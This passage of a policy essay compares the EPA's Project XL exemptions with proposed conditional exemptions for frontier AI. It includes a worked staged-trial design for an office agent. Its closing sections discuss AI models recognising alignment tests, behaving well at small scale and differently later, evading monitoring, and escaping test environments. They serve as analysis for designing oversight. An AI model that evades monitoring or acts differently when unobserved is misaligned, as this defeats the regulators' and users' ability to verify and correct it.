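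The default rule cost some companies enough to make the offer attractive. Intel's semiconductor plant in Chandler, Arizona, needed 30 to 50 permit reviews a year as it changed equipment and processes. Its agreement replaced them with a single cap on the plant's air emissions. Intel avoided millions of dollars' worth of delays, and in return it published its environmental data online and reused most of its treated water.

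Under Project XL, the EPA required each project to produce "superior environmental performance", but at first it set no baseline for measuring it. *Regulatory Reinvention and Project XL* (Steinzor 1996), a law professor's critique, pointed out that a company could claim an improvement over its actual emissions, over what its permits allowed, or over what it expected to emit after expanding. An old plant with a generous permit could therefore promise an improvement while polluting more than before. The paper company Weyerhaeuser submitted a ten-page list of exemptions it wanted, including one from future state and local fees, and EPA staff questioned many of them.

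The missing baseline also caused trouble for companies with good records. The manufacturer 3M had voluntarily cut pollution at its plant in Hutchinson, Minnesota, and wanted credit for the cuts under a flexible cap. The EPA worried that the plant's actual emissions might rise while staying within its legal limits. Lund, who was managing the program at the EPA when she wrote *Project XL*, reports that the two sides devised a test comparing the plant's emissions with and without the agreement. The test was so complex that they would have struggled to explain it to the public, and 3M did not want it to be enforceable. The company withdrew in 1996.

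Wiessner (2002), in *Regulatory Innovation*, described the failed talks over 3M's plan from the perspective of an environmental group that took part. The group thought the plan was worth the risk, given its safeguards. 3M feared that the EPA could declare the plant noncompliant even if its emissions were far below the existing limits. The collapse discouraged nearly every other company in the state from proposing a project.

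### What the negotiations cost

*The Economics of Tailored Regulation and the Implications for Project XL*, by Krupnick, Boyd and colleagues, reports a 1998 survey of companies and EPA regional offices. It found that negotiating an agreement cost the average facility $350,000 and the regional office another $110,000. *The Cost of Developing Site-Specific Environmental Regulations* (1999), which covers the survey's 11 projects, gives an average of over $450,000 per firm, apparently because it includes the EPA's share. A later paper, *Tailored regulation*, puts the firm's cost at about $325,000, not counting new pollution equipment.

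About half of the cost came from dealing with the EPA's regional offices and getting final approval from headquarters. Talks with local residents and environmental groups accounted for only about a fifth. Survey respondents most often blamed poor coordination among EPA offices and unclear guidelines for superior performance. The most complex proposals cost the most, although they were also the most likely to teach the agency something new.

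In terms of the numerical example, the EPA had added a cost for good and bad applicants alike. If negotiations cost an extra $90 million, even the safe developer would lose $10 million on an exemption worth $100 million, so the regulator would have to offer more to attract anyone. Using a formal model of two competing firms, Krupnick and colleagues also find that as the cost of taking part rises, the regulator has to offer more relief and can demand less environmental improvement.

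Large companies could absorb these costs more easily. Weyerhaeuser expected its project to save $10 million in future capital spending, nearly 30 times the average facility's negotiating cost. A small plant that hoped to save $200,000 would have lost money. Almost all the firms in the survey were relatively large.

Applicants also faced long delays. The EPA had promised agreements within six months, but the early ones took more than a year. The window maker Andersen was on course to wait over four years for its permit, though it sought relief from only two federal rules. The company caused some of the delay itself. Wiessner found that Andersen and other applicants hesitated to be candid because they feared regulators would use the information against them. A program meant to draw out information can therefore fail if applicants think it is safer to withhold it.

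### A promise without a statute

Congress had never given the EPA explicit authority to run Project XL, and agency staff had a motto for it: "If it isn't illegal, it isn't XL." The EPA initially planned to promise participants that it would not enforce certain rules against them, but neighbors, environmental groups and competitors could still have sued a company for breaking those rules. The agency later used permits and rules written for individual sites, which gave companies more protection but took longer. A 1999 bill would have authorized such agreements, but Congress did not pass it.

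In *Environmental Protection* (2002), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the missing authority also made EPA staff more cautious. Staff worried that any departure from the regulations would bring lawsuits. One regional official described the many layers of review as "death by 1,000 cuts". Environmental officials in 15 states discussed 20 innovative proposals with the GAO, including some outside Project XL, and in 14 cases ranked the EPA's culture as the largest or second-largest federal obstacle.

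### Results measured against a negotiated baseline

According to the EPA's 2001 report, 19 projects had eliminated 28,319 tons of common air pollutants and recycled 20,540 tons of solid waste since 1997. The report also describes gains at individual plants, such as Weyerhaeuser's mill, which cut solid waste by 30 percent and the suspended solids in its wastewater by 20 percent.

These figures do not show how much the program achieved overall, because the companies supplied the data and the EPA calculated emission reductions by comparing actual emissions with each project's baseline. A plant run by Imation, a maker of data storage products, was allowed to emit 150 tons of certain air pollutants a year and emitted 22 tons in 2000. The EPA presented this as an 85 percent reduction from the allowed level, but it does not show that the plant polluted less than before. Weyerhaeuser's agreement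 was expected to cut its allowable emissions by 60 percent, while its actual emissions of several pollutants fell by 8 to 18 percent.

The totals are also hard to reconcile. Lund reported that three early projects had eliminated 2,636 tons of volatile organic compounds, which help form smog. The 2001 report gives only 2,467 tons for 19 projects over a longer period. The EPA may have left out one of the early projects or recalculated its baseline, but the report does not explain the difference.

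Project XL was supposed to improve the rules for everyone, but it had limited success in doing so. The failed talks with 3M led the EPA to give makers of magnetic tape another way to comply with an air pollution rule. However, the EPA conceded in a draft strategy, which the GAO summarized, that a decade of such experiments had produced disparate projects and no consistent way to expand the successful ones.

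Project XL is fair evidence that companies will trade information and environmental commitments for flexibility. It also shows why regulators should decide what applicants must prove before opening negotiations. NHTSA's exemptions have a firmer legal basis than Project XL had, and the FDA agreed on accuracy targets with IDx before its trial, so both agencies could avoid the EPA's worst mistakes.

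### Capture and public scrutiny

An agency that wants its exemption program to succeed may start to measure success by its approvals. Steinzor thought this was happening at the EPA, where the office running Project XL lacked technical expertise and had to get projects started quickly. The agency also let each company organize its own consultation. Hadco, a manufacturer that wanted to ship its wastewater sludge directly to Canada for recycling, wrote that it had sought "no active support" from outside groups but did not expect communities to object.

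A public docket lets anyone read an application and respond to it, which makes such deals harder to hide. It can also improve decisions, as it did when commenters questioned Nuro's crumple zone. But outsiders need time and expertise to find the gaps in an application. The EPA eventually offered community groups up to $25,000 per project for technical help, about a fourteenth of what the average facility spent on negotiations.

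Steinzor wanted the EPA or the applicant to pay for independent experts, and she wanted companies to disclose the same standard information. She did not propose giving outside groups a veto, which would probably have driven companies away, but she wanted dissenters to be able to file minority reports. Wiessner's experience supports a similar role for outsiders. She found them most useful for holding companies and agencies to their commitments, not for settling technical details.

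### Fairness to competitors

An exemption can help one firm at its rivals' expense. In the model by Krupnick and colleagues, a less efficient firm with an exemption can take sales from a more efficient one without it, and total industry profits can fall. Giving later applicants the same terms would address this problem but weaken the incentive to go first. Suppose a safe developer would spend $20 million on evidence and $30 million on negotiations for an exemption worth $100 million. If rivals could immediately copy its terms, and this cut the exemption's value to $40 million, the developer would lose $10 million by applying.

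The FDA's treatment of eye-disease software is a reasonable compromise. IDx had the market for autonomous screening to itself for 28 months before the agency cleared EyeArt, and later companies still had to produce their own clinical data. Equal terms should mean that every applicant faces the same test, and that later applicants can't rely on the first company's results from a different product.

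### Revocation and changed terms

A regulator may hesitate to revoke an exemption once many people depend on the product or a company has invested heavily because of it. Passengers may have given up their cars, and patients may have no other convenient way to renew a prescription. In 2000, Intel decided to build a $2 billion factory at its Arizona site, where the emissions cap made expansion easier. When its agreement neared its end in 2001, the company and its regulators were already discussing another five years. Intel's good record justified renewal, but ending the agreement would have been painful even if the company had performed badly.

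Expiry dates help because the regulator must then decide to continue an exemption rather than find the courage to end it. Steinzor proposed a normal limit of five years for Project XL agreements. Renewal can become a formality, so the company should have to use its record to justify each one. The regulator can also reduce a service in stages, which is a more credible threat than a complete shutdown because it is easier to carry out.

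Developers have the opposite fear, that the regulator will change the terms after they have spent their money. In the numerical example, a 50 percent chance of losing the exemption halfway through would reduce its value by a quarter. A safe developer with a $100 million exemption would still apply, but one with a $25 million exemption would not, because the expected value would fall below the developer's $20 million cost. The risk therefore deters modest but useful projects first.

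A regulator can reduce this fear by stating in advance which results would lead to tighter limits and giving the company time to fix minor breaches. It still needs emergency powers, because nobody can list every danger beforehand. But the right to end an exemption for any reason, which the CFPB kept in its first letter to Upstart, adds uncertainty even for companies that behave well.

### People outside the deal

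A bargain can satisfy both the company and the regulator while harming other people. Suppose an unsafe product would cause $200 million of harm to bystanders, who could recover half of that in court. The unsafe developer's expected gain of $30 million from the most valuable exemption would then become a loss of $70 million. An exemption from a safety rule should therefore leave people's right to sue intact, and the company should carry enough insurance to pay any damages. Lawsuits work less well for pollution and other harms that are hard to trace to one source.

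Comparing total harm before and after an exemption can also hide who bears it. Some Project XL proposals grouped pollutants under one cap, so a company could reduce total emissions while releasing more of the most toxic chemical in the group. The same problem could arise with the "overall safety" test for vehicles if better protection for passengers offset a greater danger to pedestrians. Regulators can prevent such trades by setting a separate limit for each group of people at risk.

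## Conditional exemptions for advanced AI

In December 2026 no American statute required developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose AI model, one that can write software, answer medical questions and do office work. A developer has little reason to offer evidence and accept oversight in exchange for an exemption when no rule bars release. Bills now before Congress could change that.

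### What developers already have to do

Three states regulate the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Their laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a company's published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives them 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

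An exemption from these laws would spare a developer some paperwork and a modest legal risk, so a regulator could not ask for much in return. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest of them.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have also voluntarily promised the White House that they will hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. These promises resemble the conditions of an exemption, but a company that broke them would not lose any legal permission.

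In practice, the federal government has had more influence over releases than the statutes suggest. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model in stages, with access approved customer by customer (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, 2026). A month later, CNBC reported that officials were deciding which organizations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

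In August, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing these models, but it had not published the framework when CBS News released *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and asks which models it covers and who has access to the framework.

Approving customers one at a time is a form of staged release and may be sensible for a model that could help hackers. But a developer that has not seen the terms can't tell what evidence it would need to get wider access, and the public can't tell what the government received in return. NHTSA, by contrast, published most of its conditions for Zoox.

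### Bills that would create a stricter default

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe this in *The strongest AI bills yet* as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

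The draft SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would have government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government could also limit how fast a company's models grew in capability and require a set level of human oversight. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

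The sponsors' outline also includes civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The emergency power would apply almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

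A third bill, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards. The July version required large developers to undergo annual independent audits, and all frontier developers to publish a report on each new model before or when they deployed it (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026)).

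The possible value of an exemption differs greatly among these rules:

| Default rule | Status in December 2026 | What an exemption could offer a developer |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | In force in California; due in January in New York and Illinois | Less reporting and, in Illinois, fewer audits |
| White House testing framework | Voluntary | Unclear, because the terms are not public |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Probably less auditing and reporting |
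| MONITOR Act | Proposed | A limited release before full approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Limited release or internal use before a model meets every standard |

If the government has to act to block a release, delay favors the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a proposed framework in which federal evaluators would test each model but could not block it, and developers could release the model if testing ran past a deadline. It warned that the requirement would be only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up. When the developer has to wait for approval, a slow agency can keep a product off the market without ever making a decision, as NHTSA did with GM's Origin. A conditional exemption could avoid both problems by allowing a small release while the full evaluation continues.

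Conditional exemptions would require an agency willing to refuse them. In November, the Associated Press reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing center had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Such an arrangement would make it harder to trust a decision to grant or refuse an exemption to a politically important company.

### Three waiver schemes

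Lawmakers have designed waiver schemes for AI. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let companies apply for waivers from federal agency rules. Texas created a sandbox in a 2025 AI law that took effect in January 2026. The EU AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes, alone or jointly, in which national authorities supervise the development and testing of new AI systems.

| | SANDBOX Act | Texas | EU AI Act |
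|---|---|---|---|
| Relief | Waiver of agency rules | Waiver of state licensing and other requirements, but not the AI law's own prohibitions | No fines under the Act for firms that follow the agreed plan and official guidance in good faith |
| Showing | Benefits that outweigh foreseeable risks, and a plan to reduce those risks | The system's benefits and effects on consumers, privacy and public safety; a plan to reduce harm; compliance with federal AI law | A plan for development and testing, agreed with the authority |
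| Conditions | A written agreement; notice of harm within 72 hours; three reports in the first two years | Quarterly reports | Direct supervision; measures to reduce any significant risk found |
| Duration | Two years, renewable four times | Up to 36 months, with extensions for good cause | Set for each project, with extensions possible |
| Ending early | For breaking the agreement, after at least 30 days to correct the problem | For undue risk to public safety or welfare, or for violating federal law | When the authority finds risks that no measure can adequately reduce |

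None of the three schemes requires anything like IDx's trial before admitting a company. In that respect, they resemble the FCA's sandbox more than the FDA's review. Acceptable benefits under the SANDBOX Act include greater efficiency for the applicant's own business, so a company could apply without claiming to help anyone else.

The European scheme offers the least relief because a firm must still obey the law and pay for any damage it causes. Its protection from fines is also of little use until the firm's duties take effect. A July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, firms testing such systems may value official advice more than protection from fines.

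The SANDBOX Act covers agency rules and guidance, so it could not waive a state law or an approval requirement that Congress wrote into a statute. It could apparently waive regulations that an agency wrote under such a statute. Its more immediate use would be in areas such as medicine and transport. NHTSA's vehicle standards are agency rules, so a robotaxi company might be able to seek a waiver under the act, without the limit of 2,500 vehicles a year that applies to Part 555 exemptions.

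### The dispute over the SANDBOX Act

Under the bill reproduced in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), a company would apply to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a waiver of a rule. The director would have 14 days to send the application to the agency responsible for the rule, which would then have 90 days to decide, with one possible extension of 30 days. If the agency missed the deadline, the director would presume that it had no objection, and the director could proceed. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the director, who could approve the waiver anyway.

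Supporters think this would bring decisions in months instead of years. The chip designer Arm welcomed the bill because it "reduces uncertainty that slows innovation", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS*. In the committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, Cruz supports the bill by citing Utah's sandbox for all industries and financial sandboxes in more than 50 countries. A federal program could also relax federal rules, which Arizona's sandbox could not. But the best research on Britain's financial sandbox found that it helped firms raise money, and did not show that it made their customers better off.

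An advocacy group quoted in Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight* objected that companies could get waivers because an agency was slow, and that the OSTP director would have "unprecedented power" to override agencies. Cruz said when announcing the bill that a sandbox "is not a free pass", and the bill's text partly supports this. Consumers could still sue for damages, companies would have to disclose that a product was a temporary test, and any rule not mentioned in the agreement would still apply.

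The deadline is a serious weakness. Each company would have to accept terms that reduce the risks described in the agency's record of its decision, but if the agency never submits a record, there are no listed risks for the terms to address. The companies whose applications received the least scrutiny might therefore get the fewest conditions. NHTSA took 11 months to decide Zoox's commercial application, so a busy agency could easily miss a deadline of 90 or even 120 days.

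The bill's rules for ending a waiver are also weak. The director could revoke one only if the company broke its agreement and failed to correct the problem in time. The bill contains no separate emergency power to suspend a waiver if a product injures people while its maker is following every term. An agency could write thresholds for suspension into the agreement, but it would have to anticipate the need for them.

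Its definition of danger also suits ordinary products better than advanced AI. A "health and safety risk" must be "likely to cause" bodily harm, death or a substantial effect on health. A model with a 1 percent chance of helping someone carry out a mass poisoning might not meet that definition, even though the expected harm would be enormous.

Each year the director would also send Congress a list of rules to repeal or amend, which Congress would consider under expedited procedures. Using experience with waivers to improve rules is a good idea, and ACUS recommends something similar. However, the list could include any rule the director thought Congress should repeal "for any reason", even if no company had ever tested a product without it.

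As of May 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2750* listed no action on the bill after September 10, 2025, when Cruz introduced it and the Senate referred it to committee.

Other groups want Congress to begin with stronger rules. In a letter to Senate leaders published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. The letter does not discuss exemptions, but such standards would make the default rules strict enough for an exemption to be worth seeking.

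### A worked example

Suppose Congress has passed an approval law like the MONITOR Act, and full approval of a new product takes about a year. A developer has built an AI agent that can operate a customer's software by itself. The developer asks for a conditional exemption so office workers can use the agent for three tasks: matching invoices to payments, updating customer records, and scheduling meetings. These tasks usually have a right answer, so mistakes are fairly easy to count.

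The regulator might set these terms for a first stage lasting 12 weeks:

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Scale | 1,000 volunteers, the three tasks only, and human approval for every payment or deletion |
| Showing | Fewer mistakes than experienced office workers on 2,000 past cases; no unauthorized action in 3,000 cases designed to provoke one |
| Outside testing | A laboratory chosen by the regulator and paid by the developer selects the cases and tests a locked version of the agent |
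| Incidents | A report within 24 hours of any injury, financial loss, security breach or attempt to evade monitoring; monthly counts of unauthorized actions for each version |
| Model changes | Planned changes must pass the same tests before release; all others need the regulator's approval |
| Expansion | No more than two unauthorized actions in 12 weeks |
| Suspension | Six unauthorized actions in 12 weeks, or a single attempt to evade monitoring or attack another computer |

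An unauthorized action here means that the agent used a file, account or program without the customer's permission. The regulator would have to define this in writing before the trial. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and the Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years later officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

The thresholds depend on how many errors the regulator can tolerate. If each volunteer gives the agent 20 tasks a week, it will complete 240,000 tasks in 12 weeks. Suppose the regulator accepts one unauthorized action per 100,000 tasks. An agent with exactly that error rate would average 2.4 unauthorized actions over the 12 weeks, but would still have about a 4 percent chance of reaching six and facing suspension.

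An agent with four times the acceptable rate of unauthorized actions would average 9.6 of them. It would avoid suspension about 8 percent of the time but qualify for expansion less than 1 percent of the time. An acceptable agent would qualify on its first attempt only 57 percent of the time. An agent with three to five unauthorized actions would stay at the same size for another 12 weeks. This might frustrate a good developer, but a looser limit would let more bad agents expand.

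The rule of three also helps determine how fast the trial should grow. After *n* tasks without an attempt to attack another computer, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. A second stage with *k* times as many tasks could therefore produce up to 3*k* attempts:

| Growth at each stage | Attacks possible in the next stage after a clean one | Time to pass 5 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 15 | 72 weeks |
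| 20 times | 60 | 36 weeks |

Faster growth would bring the product to customers sooner but expose them to more of the risk that the previous stage could not rule out. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but every copy of an agent has the same flaws, so a trick posted online could make thousands of copies misbehave on the same day. A cap on users limits that damage even if the agent had a clean record beforehand.

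The exemption also has to be worth more than waiting for full approval. Fees from 1,000 office workers would matter little to a large AI company. The regulator could make the offer more attractive by counting good results from each stage toward full approval.

### Comparators, uses and updates

The example avoids the lack of an agreed comparator by using tasks that office workers already do. The developer could add more tasks, each with its own test. But people use general-purpose models for thousands of purposes, including companionship, political advice and scientific research, and many of these have no right answer or obvious human standard. Conditions could make an exemption workable for particular tasks, but the test results would not prove that the whole model is safe.

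Limiting a model's tasks does not remove its other abilities. An agent that can operate office software might search for passwords if someone tricked it or if it pursued a task too aggressively. Technical restrictions can reduce this risk, and the regulator can have experts try to get around them.

Deliberate misuse is harder to study in a staged release. None of the 1,000 volunteers is likely to want help making a weapon, so their use of the model would provide almost no evidence about how it responds to someone who does. Utah's prescribing pilots had a smaller version of this problem, since only ineligible patients could test the rules for excluding them. A regulator can hire testers to pose as criminals, but the testers may not think of everything real criminals would try.

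Frequent updates are easier to manage. Under the example's plan for model changes, the developer could release a planned update as soon as it passed its tests, which would avoid the delay that led Upstart to leave its agreement with the CFPB. But evidence from the old version would not fully apply to the new one. If the developer released a new version every four weeks, each would complete only 80,000 tasks before being replaced. A clean record could then rule out a rate above about one in 27,000, compared with one in 80,000 for a version used throughout the 12 weeks.

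The regulator could keep the number of users fixed after a major change until the new version had its own track record. Developers would then have to choose between updating quickly and expanding quickly, which is reasonable if an update could introduce a new danger.

### Models that suspect a test

The evidence in the example comes from tests before release, but a model may suspect that it is being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that in 96 percent of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

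This weakens the case for relying on a clean test, though it does not show that the model behaved better because of its suspicion, or that it would misbehave at work. An evaluator can't be sure that the model would act the same way if it thought the situation was real. IDx's trial did not have this problem, because software that only examines photographs of eyes cannot recognize a trial.

It would help to know how often the model suspects it is being tested during ordinary use. If it does so almost as often as in actual tests, its suspicions give it little basis for behaving differently in the two settings. If it rarely does, good behavior in tests is much weaker evidence.

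Conditions on the exemption can reduce this problem. The laboratory could build its tests from real office records, which would make them harder for the system to recognize as tests. The regulator could also compare the rate of unauthorized actions in tests with the rate in use, and treat a large difference as a reason to stop expansion. The early stages of use would then provide some evidence that tests before release cannot.

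However, this depends on somebody noticing when the agent misbehaves. If monitoring caught only half of unauthorized actions, an agent would have taken about 12 by the time monitors counted six. The regulator could estimate the share caught by having testers secretly stage violations, and then adjust the thresholds.

None of the conditions in the example could address a model that behaved well while it had few users and limited access, then behaved differently once it had more of both. Staged expansion assumes that behavior in one stage predicts behavior in the next. That assumption is fairly safe for eye-disease software, but nobody can yet verify it for a model that recognizes its circumstances.

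### Internal use and published weights

A limit on customers does not restrict a developer's own use of a model. AI companies use new models for their own software and research before release, sometimes with access to valuable systems. When releasing the SAFE AI outline, Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The coalition letter from ARI calls for more examination of models before companies deploy them internally.

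If the law required permission only for release, an exemption would come too late to control the risks of internal use. Under a law like the SAFE AI Act, which covers internal use, a regulator could let a developer use an untested model for a few kinds of work on an isolated network, with outside monitors reviewing what it did. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model in internal use, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Such conditions would reduce the risk, but an agency might not know about an internal model unless the company reported it.

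Conditions on an exemption cannot reverse the publication of a model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Zoox can withdraw its vehicles, and the developer in the example can switch off its agent because customers reach it through the company's computers. But once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies, limit who uses them or make anyone install a safer version. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

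The regulator could forbid the developer from publishing the weights during the trial and require strong security against theft, since a stolen copy would be as hard to recover as a published one. If the developer later wanted to publish the weights, the regulator would need to demand all of its evidence first, because it could not start by limiting the release to 1,000 users.
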